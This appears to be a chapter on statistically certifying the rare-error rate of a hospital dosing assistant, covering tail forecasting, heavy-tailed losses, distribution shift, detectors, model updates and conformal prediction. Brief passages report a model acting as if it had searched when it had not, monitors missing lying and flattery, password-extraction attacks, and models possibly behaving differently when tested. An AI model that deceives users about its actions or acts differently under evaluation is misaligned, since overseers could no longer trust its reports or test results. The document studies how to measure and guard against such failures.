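An ordinary test records only whether each answer was a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure each question's failure probability *p*, which is the share of answers that would be failures if the model answered the same question many times. A question with a failure probability of one in 1,000 will nearly always pass an ordinary test, but it still shows how close the model comes to failing. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

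score = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with the failure probability. The tester takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of its rarity. In a test of 1,000 questions, about one question in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about two in 1,000 reach the second-highest. Extending the line gives the score that one question in 10,000 or 100,000 would reach.

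The table shows a simplified example for the dosing assistant, with a line through two points instead of ten.

| Number of questions | Highest failure probability | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −2.63 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | −1.81 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | −1.41 | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of questions adds 0.41 to the score. If the line held for all questions, the assistant would give about 1.3 confident wrong doses per million answers, well under the hospitals' limit of 10 per million. More than 90% of those errors would come from the riskiest one in 1,000 questions.

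The straight line comes from a theorem about maxima. If the highest of many independent values settles into a stable pattern as their number grows, after suitable rescaling, that pattern must belong to one of three families. The Fréchet family covers power laws, in which extreme values become rare only slowly, and the Weibull family covers values with an upper limit. Jones and colleagues assume the third, the Gumbel family, for which the share *S* of questions scoring above a high value *x* is approximately

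*S* ≈ exp(−(*x* − μ)/β)

where μ and β are constants. The logarithm of *S* is then a straight line in *x*. Jones and colleagues justify the choice by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls steadily as the logarithm of the computing effort rises. They suggest that searching through more questions for the riskiest one works like additional training effort. The analogy makes the line plausible, but only experiments can show whether it holds.

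### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each topic. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends largely on ordinary requests.

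| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the highest probability | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 orders of magnitude |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in the chance of at least one failure | 1.3 orders of magnitude | 2.5 orders of magnitude |

The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest probability in 72% of cases, and in 86% when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. But an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The error of 1.3 orders of magnitude in the last row is a factor of 20, and the forecast for the dosing assistant is only about eight times below the limit, so the hospitals could not approve it on the forecast alone.

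The experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. To stay within that range, the hospitals would have to measure failure probabilities for at least 10,000 questions. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source. They studied harmful instructions and choices such as seeking power, not factual errors.

Measuring the probability of rare failures by sampling takes many samples. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling by calculating the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, but this misses every other way of giving the same help. Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, and Angell and colleagues used such estimates to forecast the risk from new requests. If a share *F* of requests has a failure probability of at most τ, the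 chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds τ is 1 − *F*ⁿ. They estimated *F* from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, and the forecasts closely matched the results for the other 70%. The split was random, so versions of the same request could end up in both groups, which made a close match easier to achieve.

### A rare kind of question that the test lacks

The line can be badly wrong if real use includes a risky kind of question that the test does not. Suppose one question in 20,000 is about a newborn on dialysis, and the assistant gets half of these wrong. A test of 1,000 questions has a 95% chance of including no such question. The tester would then forecast that the highest failure probability among 100,000 questions is 1.7%, when it is actually 50%. Questions about newborns on dialysis would alone lead to 2.5 wrong doses per 100,000 answers, which is above the hospitals'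 limit.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took real chatbot prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. They trace such errors to chance variation in the test, tails that curve away from a straight line, and rare kinds of input missing from the test.

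A better forecasting formula cannot help if a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small group that represents the test and a large group that represents real use. They fit the line to the small group, measure how far the line misses the highest scores in the large group, and adjust the model to reduce the miss.

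Without a safeguard, the method can make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one experiment, the forecast improved, but the model's highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only the parts of each adjustment that would lower a risk score.

In the password experiment, users try to extract a password that the model is told to keep secret. About 0.3% of the prompts are especially effective attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. On new passwords, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, or the typical error by a factor of about eight. Training the model only to leak less made it about as safe but cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

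The advantage was less clear in a second experiment, in which a program had to cross a grid without stepping into traps. The new training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance cut it by a factor of 15. After a statistical correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 and 26. On the toxic prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of 3.2.

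These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the final tests used only kinds of input that had also appeared in training. If the hospitals had enough questions about newborns on dialysis to train on, they could use the method to make errors on those questions more predictable. The method would not help with kinds of questions that nobody had collected.

### From the number of errors to the size of the harm

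A limit on the number of errors doesn't limit the harm they do. Suppose two assistants each give 100 confident wrong doses a year, exactly the hospitals' limit. With the first, every error costs $1,000 in extra monitoring, or $100,000 a year. With the second, 99 errors cost $1,000 each and one causes a permanent injury that costs $10 million. The two assistants would score the same on a test that counts only errors, although the second does about 100 times as much harm.

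The Pareto distribution is a standard model for losses like these. It has a smallest loss *m* and a tail exponent α, and the probability that a loss exceeds *x* is

P(loss > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α

A lower exponent means a heavier tail. Suppose that *m* is $1,000 and α is 1.2 for the dosing assistant's errors. Half of them then cost less than $1,800, but the average is $6,000. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, give a formula for the share of the total loss that comes from the worst share *q* of cases:

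share of total loss = *q*^((α − 1)/α)

For the worst 1% of errors, this is 0.01 to the power of one-sixth, or 46%.

| Worst share of errors | Each costs more than | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,800 | 68% |
| 1% | $46,000 | 46% |
| 0.1% | $316,000 | 32% |
| 0.01% | $2.2 million | 22% |

With 100 errors a year, the hospitals would average one error from the worst 1% each year. In 37% of years, the records would contain no example of these errors, which cause almost half of the long-run harm.

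### Why average losses settle slowly

The average of a small sample is usually too low when a few large losses make up much of the total. In half of all years, none of the assistant's 100 errors would cost more than about $63,000, and they would average about $3,400. In the other half, they would average about $8,600. A hospital that based its reserves on one of the better years would therefore set aside far too little.

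More data reduces the error of an average slowly, especially when losses are heavy-tailed. When losses have a finite variance, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, *n*, so halving it takes four times as much data. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) shows that for a class of heavy-tailed distributions with an exponent α between 1 and 2, the error shrinks as *n*^(1/α − 1). With α = 1.2, halving the error takes 64 times as much data, so the hospitals would need 64 years of records to halve the error of one year's average. Pareto losses approach the same rate in large samples.

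An average can settle slowly even when the variance is finite. Taleb calculates that an average needs 543 observations from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3 to be as stable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve.

Samples also understate how concentrated the harm is. Taleb and Douady simulated losses with an exponent of 1.1, for which the worst 1% account for 65.8% of the total. The measured share averaged 40.5% in samples of 1,000 losses, and was still 60.7% with 100 million. They recommend estimating the exponent first and calculating the share from it.

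Extreme value theory supports this approach because, for most common distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The analyst can therefore fit the tail without modelling the small losses. The Hill estimator, a standard method for power laws, uses only the *k* largest losses. It averages the differences between their logarithms and the logarithm of the smallest of the *k*, then takes the reciprocal to estimate α. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, suggest setting *k* at roughly 1% to 5% of the sample.

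Ten years of errors at the hospitals' limit would provide 1,000 losses, and the estimator would use at most 50 of them. With 50, the standard error of the exponent is about α/√*k*, or 0.17, so an estimate of 1.2 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.87 to 1.53. At an exponent of 1.53, the average loss would be $2,900. The interval also includes exponents of 1 or less, for which the average of a Pareto distribution is infinite, so sample averages keep growing as more data arrive.

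The exponent of 1.2 is invented, but real losses can have heavier tails. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and nuclear accidents, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. For banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and failed processes, estimates for eight business lines ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, and six were below 1. Medical errors may well have lighter tails than these, but the hospitals would need evidence before assuming so.

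### Real harms have a limit

One objection to this kind of model is that no real loss is infinite. A wrong dose can injure only one patient, courts award finite sums, and the world contains a finite amount of money, so the average loss must be finite.

That is correct, but it may not make the average easier to estimate. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, point out that data rarely contain losses near a very distant limit, so a distribution with such a limit looks the same in the data as one without. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) makes the same argument about pandemics. Their death tolls cannot exceed the world's population, but the tail appears unlimited in the historical record.

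The table shows how the average depends on the limit when every loss above the limit is counted as equal to it. The smallest loss is again $1,000.

| Largest possible loss | Average if α = 1.2 | Average if α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $4,700 | $24,000 |
| $10 million | $5,200 | $50,000 |
| $1 billion | $5,700 | $208,000 |
| No limit | $6,000 | infinite |

With an exponent of 1.2, a limit of $1 billion lowers the average by 5%, so the objection hardly changes the calculation. With an exponent of 0.7, the limit determines the answer, but the data cannot show where it is, because only one error in 16,000 would reach $1 billion, or about one every 160 years at 100 errors a year.

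Taleb and Cirillo propose a way to estimate the average loss when the analyst knows an upper limit on losses from other sources. They stretch the scale of losses so that the limit moves to infinity while ordinary losses hardly change, fit a power law to the stretched values, and convert the result back to get an average they call the shadow mean. The shadow mean is always finite, but *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) notes that this follows from the limit built into the transformation. Taleb and Cirillo find that cutting the distribution off abruptly gives a higher average than their method does, especially when the exponent is below 1. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) mentions another option, attaching a lighter tail far out in the distribution.

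The objection is much stronger when the limit is low and well known. For example, if the hospitals' infusion pumps block any dose above a safe maximum, the most extreme overdoses cannot reach patients through those pumps, however wrong the assistant's answer is.

### What can still be bounded

If no error can cost more than *B*, the average loss per answer is at most *B* times the failure rate, so a bound on the failure rate also gives a bound on the average loss. Conformal methods for controlling an average loss need a cap too. After 300,000 clean trials and with a cap of $1 million, the hospitals can say with 95% statistical confidence that the average loss is at most $10 per answer, or $100 million a year. This bound is valid for any distribution of losses below the cap, but it is calculated as if every error cost the full $1 million. If the losses followed the Pareto distribution with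 an exponent of 1.2, 100 errors a year would cost about $470,000 on average.

A $1 million limit in an insurance policy caps the insurer's loss, but a patient's injury can cost more. In the Pareto example, about a fifth of the expected loss lies above that limit and falls on the hospital or the patient.

Quantiles remain measurable even when the average loss is infinite. The 99th percentile is the loss that only 1% of errors exceed. If a loss above it counts as a failure, the calculation is the same as for a zero-failure test with a limit of one in 100. The largest loss among 299 independent, representative errors is therefore an upper bound on that percentile with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the tail. Chen and Wang recommend methods based on ranked losses whenever an infinite average is possible. At the target rate, however, collecting 299 errors would take about three years of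 answers.

Expected shortfall is the average loss beyond a quantile. It measures how bad the worst cases are, which the quantile itself, called value at risk in finance, does not. In the Pareto example, the 99th percentile is $46,000, but the average loss in the worst 1% of errors is six times as high, at about $279,000. Capping losses at $1 million would leave the 99th percentile unchanged but lower the expected shortfall to about $153,000. Expected shortfall is the more informative measure for the hospitals, but without a cap it is as hard to estimate as any other average over a heavy tail. It is infinite if the exponent is 1 or less.

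Setting a separate, stricter limit on severe errors, like the one for doses at least ten times too high, avoids the need to estimate the distribution. But a limit on errors that cost more than $50,000 doesn't cap how large those losses can be.

### One error repeated to many users

So far, each loss has come from one patient. But thousands of people can use the same model, and it can give them all the same wrong answer. If the assistant's 100 errors a year are unrelated, their number will stay between about 80 and 120 in most years. Suppose instead that its only mistake is that it always doubles the dose of a rarely used antibiotic, which accounts for one question in 100,000. In an ordinary year, it would still make about 100 errors. But if a shortage of the usual drug made hospitals switch to this one, its share of questions could rise to one in 1,000, and the assistant would give about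 830 wrong doses in a month.

A cap on each patient's loss does not limit the total in such a case. With a cap of $1 million per patient, the 830 errors could still cost $830 million. Taleb and Cirillo describe the same problem in reinsurance, where companies insure insurers. Every contract has a maximum claim, but a reinsurer can hold many contracts exposed to the same source of risk. To limit the total, a contract would need a cap on all losses from one cause.

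Insurers worry more about many related claims than about single large ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle one $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar reports that the reinsurance broker gave a similar warning and said existing methods are poorly suited to modelling how such losses accumulate.

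Using the same model in more hospitals, or running more copies of it, does little to make the errors independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarizes an argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that institutions using the same model lose the benefit of having several decision-makers, because their errors coincide. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the effect in a simulated betting market. The errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten agents provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone.

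Using several providers may help, but only to the extent that their models make different mistakes. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, reports on research in which the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that losses can spread even between clients with different providers. Hospitals using different assistants could all give the same wrong dose if the assistants had learned it from the same faulty document.

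Private insurers may be unable to cover the largest of these events. CSIS, a Washington think tank, proposes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that Congress prepare a federal backstop for correlated AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. The proposal is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law that sets up shared cover for nuclear accidents.

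## When deployment differs from the test

After 300,000 clean trials, the bound on the dosing assistant's failure rate holds only for the mix of questions in the test. Suppose the hospitals open a transplant ward, and 0.1% of questions are now about drugs that prevent organ rejection, which the test left out. If the assistant confidently gives the wrong dose for 5% of these questions, that adds 5 errors per 100,000 answers (0.1% × 5%). This is five times the target, even if the assistant makes no other mistakes. The same increase would go unnoticed in a system that fails 10% of the time.

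### How far a shift can move the failure rate

As before, *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities of question *x* in real use and in the test. If *f*(*x*) is the chance that the assistant fails on it, the difference between the two failure rates is

real rate − test rate = Σ *f*(*x*) × (*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*))

Since *f*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest if the assistant always fails on questions that are more common in real use and never fails on the others. It then equals the total variation distance *d*, which is the share of real questions that would have to change to match the mix in the test. If *p* is the failure rate in the test, then

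real rate ≤ *p* + *d*

In the worst case, a difference of 1% therefore adds 1,000 errors per 100,000 answers, which is 1,000 times the hospitals' target. If the assistant never fails on any question more than 5% of the time, the increase is at most 5% of *d*, but the hospitals can't assume this for questions they haven't tested. They also can't easily show that *d* is tiny. To rule out just one new kind of question that makes up 1 in 100,000 of real use, they would have to look through about 300,000 real questions.

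A different assumption gives a much more useful limit. If no question is more than *W* times as common in real use as in the test, then *P*(*x*) is at most *W* × *Q*(*x*) for every question, and

real rate ≤ *W* × *p*

In the earlier example, newborns account for 0.5% of questions in a general hospital and 20% in a children's hospital, so *W* is 40. The general hospital's rate of 0.6 errors per 100,000 could therefore rise to at most 24 in the children's hospital, and it actually rises to 20. If *W* were 2, the hospitals could meet their target by running 600,000 trials without an error instead of 300,000. But *W* is infinite if real use includes even one question that could not have appeared in the test. If such questions make up a share ε of real use, and *W* is calculated from the rest, the error rate in real use is at most *W* × *p* + ε.

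### Kinds of shift

Both inequalities assume that the assistant's chance of failing on a given question stays the same. This assumption holds when new kinds of input arrive, as with the transplant ward, and when users adapt. For example, nurses who find that short questions work well may stop typing the patient's weight, which makes incomplete questions more common.

New facts change which answers are right. If a regulator halves the maximum dose of a drug, an answer that passed the test becomes an error, even though the question and the assistant are the same. Jones and colleagues point out that developers can reduce the mismatch between test and deployment by testing on questions from a trial release, but that only monitoring in use can catch changes over time.

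Changing the model or prompt can alter the probability of failure on every question at once. For example, if a developer adds an instruction to keep answers short, the assistant might omit its warning that a dose is doubtful, turning a hesitant error into a confident one. Finally, a system may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so its failure rate in the test may poorly predict its failure rate in real use.

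### Reweighting old results

If the hospitals know how the mix of questions has changed, they can sometimes reuse an old test by weighting each result by the density ratio, *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), as in importance sampling. To apply the general hospital's 300,000 clean trials to the children's hospital, they would give each of the 1,500 newborn trials a weight of 40 and every other trial a weight of 0.8.

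Unequal weights make a test less informative. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted trials that would estimate an average about as precisely:

effective sample size = (Σ *w*)² ÷ Σ *w*²

Here *w* is the weight of each trial. In this example the result is about 34,700, so the rule of three would give an upper bound of 8.6 errors per 100,000.

Even that is too optimistic for rare errors, because the assistant's failures might all concern newborns. After 1,500 newborn trials without a failure, a failure rate of one in 500 among newborns is still possible. In a hospital where newborns account for 20% of questions, that would mean 40 errors per 100,000 answers, which equals *W* × *p*. In the worst case, the 300,000 old trials provide only as much evidence as 7,500 new ones.

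For free-text questions, testers can estimate the density ratio by training a classifier to tell old test questions from recent real ones and converting its scores into ratios. These estimates will be least reliable for rare kinds of question. Reweighting cannot help with the transplant questions, because the test has no results on them to weight.

### Testing each group separately

Testers can also prepare for a change in the mix before it happens. In stratified testing, they divide real use into groups, such as combinations of drug class and age, and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate for each. If all the bounds hold at once, the overall failure rate is at most the average of the bounds, weighted by each group's share of use. If every group meets the target, any mix of the groups meets it too.

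Rare groups can have looser bounds because they contribute little to the overall error rate. If a system makes no errors in 15,000 trials on newborns, the upper bound on its error rate for newborns is 20 per 100,000 questions. That adds 0.1 per 100,000 to the overall bound where newborns account for 0.5% of questions, but 4 per 100,000 where they account for 20%. A certificate could therefore state the largest share of newborn questions for which it is valid.

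The sum uses an error bound of 100% for an untested group of questions, so a group that makes up just one question in 100,000 uses up the whole target. If the hospitals had good reason to believe that the assistant gets no more than 5% of untested questions wrong, they could allow such questions to make up 0.02% of the total, or 2,000 a year, but that would leave no room for other errors.

The mix of questions within a group can also shift. Angell and colleagues tested rewordings of several requests, including one that asked how to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated that Qwen2.5-7B had a one in 5,000 chance of answering the original request harmfully, but a 45% chance for the worst of its 25 rewordings, even though the two meant nearly the same thing. Grouping dosing questions by drug and age would put two such wordings of a question in the same group.

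### Restricting the domain of use

The hospitals could limit the certificate to the kinds of questions they tested and have the assistant refuse the rest. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well models keep to such limits. They instructed each model to do one of 21 narrow jobs, such as medical scheduling, and then asked it unrelated exam questions, some of them disguised to look like part of the job.

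| Model | Proper questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

A reminder after each question to follow the original instructions raised Llama's refusals of disguised questions to 85.4%, with little drop in its acceptance of proper ones. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 93.8% of disguised questions but accepted only 56.6% of proper ones. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

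A high refusal rate can still leave too many errors. Suppose 1% of the dosing assistant's questions fall outside its domain, and it gives wrong answers to 5% of the out-of-domain questions it doesn't refuse. If it refuses 95% of out-of-domain questions, the ones it answers add 2.5 errors per 100,000 total questions. If it refuses 99%, they add 0.5, which is half the target.

The boundary would also be harder to recognise in a hospital, since a question about a transplant drug looks much like any other dosing question. I would rather enforce the boundary with ordinary software. If doctors have to choose the drug and age range from a list of tested combinations, a transplant question can't reach the assistant unless someone types it into a free-text field.

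### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Where a form can't enforce the boundary, a detector could send unfamiliar questions to a pharmacist. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns from about 40,000 ordinary prompts and flags text that differs clearly from them, so it needs no examples of harmful text. On a benchmark of offensive language, it caught 95% of the offensive texts and wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary prompts, while the best competing method wrongly flagged 75%. It also worked in more than 14 languages after training only on English examples. But the offensive texts and the ordinary prompts came from different collections, so they probably also differed in style, which made them easier to separate.

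The gain was much smaller in a test designed around unforeseen failures. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a safety classifier on data that left out seven kinds of failure, including extreme flattery and lying about failed software commands. With a low rate of false alarms on familiar conversations, the classifier alone caught 39% of these failures on average. Adding two detectors of unfamiliar inputs raised this to 45%, a bigger improvement than using a classifier 20 times larger. But a detector that caught 45% of the wrong transplant doses would still leave 2.75 errors per 100,000 answers. Such detectors also flag harmless but unusual questions, which adds to the pharmacists' work.

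*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that some errors are unavoidable because users want to know whether an input comes from a different population, but common detectors check whether it produces unusual activity inside the model or an unsure prediction. A transplant question can be new to the assistant and still produce neither sign.

Programs built to detect wrong answers directly also do worse on unfamiliar material. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes. These are small programs that use a language model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is reliable. Each probe was scored on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of answers. On short answers from a Llama model, one of the best probes scored 0.63 on familiar data but only 0.32 when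 trained on a single dataset from a different task. The probability the model assigned to its own answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 in both cases. On long answers, the probe fell from 0.32 to 0.04, and the model's own probability was no better than chance.

Two other studies found similar limits. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), two measures that worked well within most subjects had AUROCs of only 0.57 and 0.60 when subjects were mixed. Correcting for differences between subjects improved them. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) concludes that a detector based on individual neurons needs new graded examples and retraining for each new subject. A hospital that adds a transplant ward would therefore have to grade transplant answers and retrain such a detector before relying on it there.

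### What survives a model update

An updated assistant can fail on questions the old version answered correctly, even if it is better on average, so trials of the old version can't stand in for trials of the new one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of the tasks their predecessors had solved. No single signal predicted these new errors across all tasks and updates. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest questions back to the old version, but only as a proof of concept.

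The hospitals can reuse the test questions and their answer key after an update. They could put the same 300,000 questions to the new version and grade only the doses that differ from those they had already approved. This would avoid most of the grading, though any error the grader missed the first time would be missed again. The retest is valid only if the developer hasn't used the questions to improve the assistant and the questions still resemble real use.

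Developers with access to real conversations can replay them with a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations from earlier OpenAI models, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. They used the results to forecast how often the new model would show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In these cases, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

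For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. But the replay gave a closer forecast than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

Williams and colleagues also separated the effect of old conversations from that of imperfect test conditions, such as tools that worked differently. Test conditions caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. To allow for an error of that size, the hospitals would need 750,000 clean trials. When the researchers replayed older public chats, from 2023 and 2024, instead of recent ones, the average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

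Old trials can also count in part if there is reason to think the new situation is no worse than the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, and they choose the least favourable starting beliefs that fit their assumptions. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter trials count for as much as about 120 summer ones. Further winter trials add less and less, because the assumptions limit how much confidence old evidence can provide.

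They leave software updates to future work. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an earlier version of the argument that does cover replacing one system with another. For language models, the errors that Sheng and Lu found make the assumption of "no worse than before" hard to defend at a rate of one in 100,000.

### Recipe cards

Some developers retrain their models regularly, and each training run may turn out differently. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, propose that developers publish a "recipe card" stating how often a training recipe produces a model that misses a required score. The recipe includes the starting model, the data, the settings and the software, but not the random choices that differ between runs. Choi and colleagues surveyed 300 model descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models,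 and found none that reported this rate.

The calculation is the same as for a zero-failure test, except that each trial is a whole training run. It takes 22 failure-free runs to show with 90% confidence that at most 10% of runs fail, 59 to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% fail, and 459 to show with 99% confidence that at most 1% fail.

An average score can hide these failures. Choi and colleagues used each of 36 training recipes 59 times to train detectors of false answers, and required a score of at least 0.70, where 0.50 is chance. One recipe averaged 0.88, but 12 of its 59 runs scored below 0.70. Of the 27 recipes that averaged at least 0.70, 15 scored below it in more than 10% of runs.

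The results also did not hold on new data. A recipe based on BERT, a small language model, had no failures in 59 runs when used to train models to check answers to questions. With the same training settings, it failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue data and 5 of 29 on summaries. A hospital that retrains a published model on its own records would therefore need its own recipe card.

A recipe card bounds the share of bad training runs, not the share of wrong answers, so each new version still needs its own test. The hospitals could define a good run as one whose model passes the 300,000-question test, but 59 runs would then require 17.7 million graded answers. Even if every run produced an assistant with a tenth of the target error rate, about a quarter of the assistants would fail the test by chance, so 59 passes in a row would be almost impossible.

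Recipe cards are more practical for planning updates when requirements are looser. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve planned retraining of a medical device in advance, together with the criteria each new version must meet. Under the EU's AI Act, retraining does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the original assessment. Neither framework explicitly requires developers to say how often retraining fails.

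## Conformal prediction and what its guarantee covers

Conformal prediction adjusts how cautiously an assistant answers until its average error rate meets a chosen limit, whereas a zero-failure test passes or rejects the assistant without changing it. The method uses a set of graded examples, called the calibration set, to choose a threshold. Depending on the version, the assistant then lists several possible answers, removes doubtful claims or declines questions. The method works with any model, even one whose scores are badly calibrated, but its guarantee covers only the average error rate across questions. A limit of one error in 100,000 also still requires hundreds of thousands of graded examples.

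### The split conformal algorithm

Suppose the dosing assistant gives each possible dose a probability, and the hospitals want a list of doses that contains the right one at least 80% of the time. The permitted error level, α, is then 20%. Split conformal prediction, the standard version, has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer looks wrong to the model. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gives the answer.
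2. Calculate this score for the correct answer to each of *n* calibration questions.
3. Sort the scores and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For each new question, list every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

Here are ten calibration questions, sorted by score:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
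| Probability of the right dose | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Score | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

With α = 20%, (*n* + 1)(1 − α) is 8.8, so *k* is 9 and the threshold is 0.70. The assistant therefore lists every dose with a probability of at least 0.30. If it gives 500 mg a probability of 0.60, 250 mg 0.32 and 50 mg 0.08, the list contains 500 mg and 250 mg.

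At an error level of 10%, *k* is 10 and the threshold rises to 0.95, so the list also includes 50 mg. At 5%, *k* would be 11, but there are only ten scores, so the threshold is infinite and the assistant has to list every possible dose.

### The coverage theorem

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, prove the central theorem in a form that suits language models. For lists of answers, it is

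1 − α ≤ P(the list contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)

The upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. For the threshold to be finite, α must be at least 1/(*n* + 1).

The proof uses only the rank of the new question's score when it is pooled with the ten old ones. If all orders of the 11 examples are equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 11 ranks. The list contains the right dose when the new score is among the lowest nine, so the probability that it does is 9/11, or about 82%.

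The assumption about order is called exchangeability. Independent random draws from one operational profile satisfy it, but questions whose mix drifts over time do not. The theorem holds even for a poor model, though the lists will be longer.

The probability in the theorem covers the choice of the calibration set as well as the new question. If many hospitals each drew ten examples and calculated a threshold from them, their lists would contain the right dose 82% of the time on average. But at 38% of those hospitals, the lists would contain it less than 80% of the time.

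### Filtering claims

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) aims to produce a set of sampled answers that contains at least one correct answer with a chosen probability. Such a set is not always useful. For example, a nurse who receives both 50 mg and 500 mg as possible doses still has to choose between them.

Mohri and Hashimoto keep a single answer and remove its doubtful parts. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. The most successful score came from asking GPT-4 the same question five more times and counting how many of the new answers contained the claim. The method keeps only the claims whose scores reach a threshold.

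To set the threshold, people grade every claim in the calibration answers. Suppose one answer has two true claims, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and a false claim with a score of 0.6. Any threshold above 0.6 removes the false claim, so the whole answer gets a score of 0.6. As before, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest of the answer scores.

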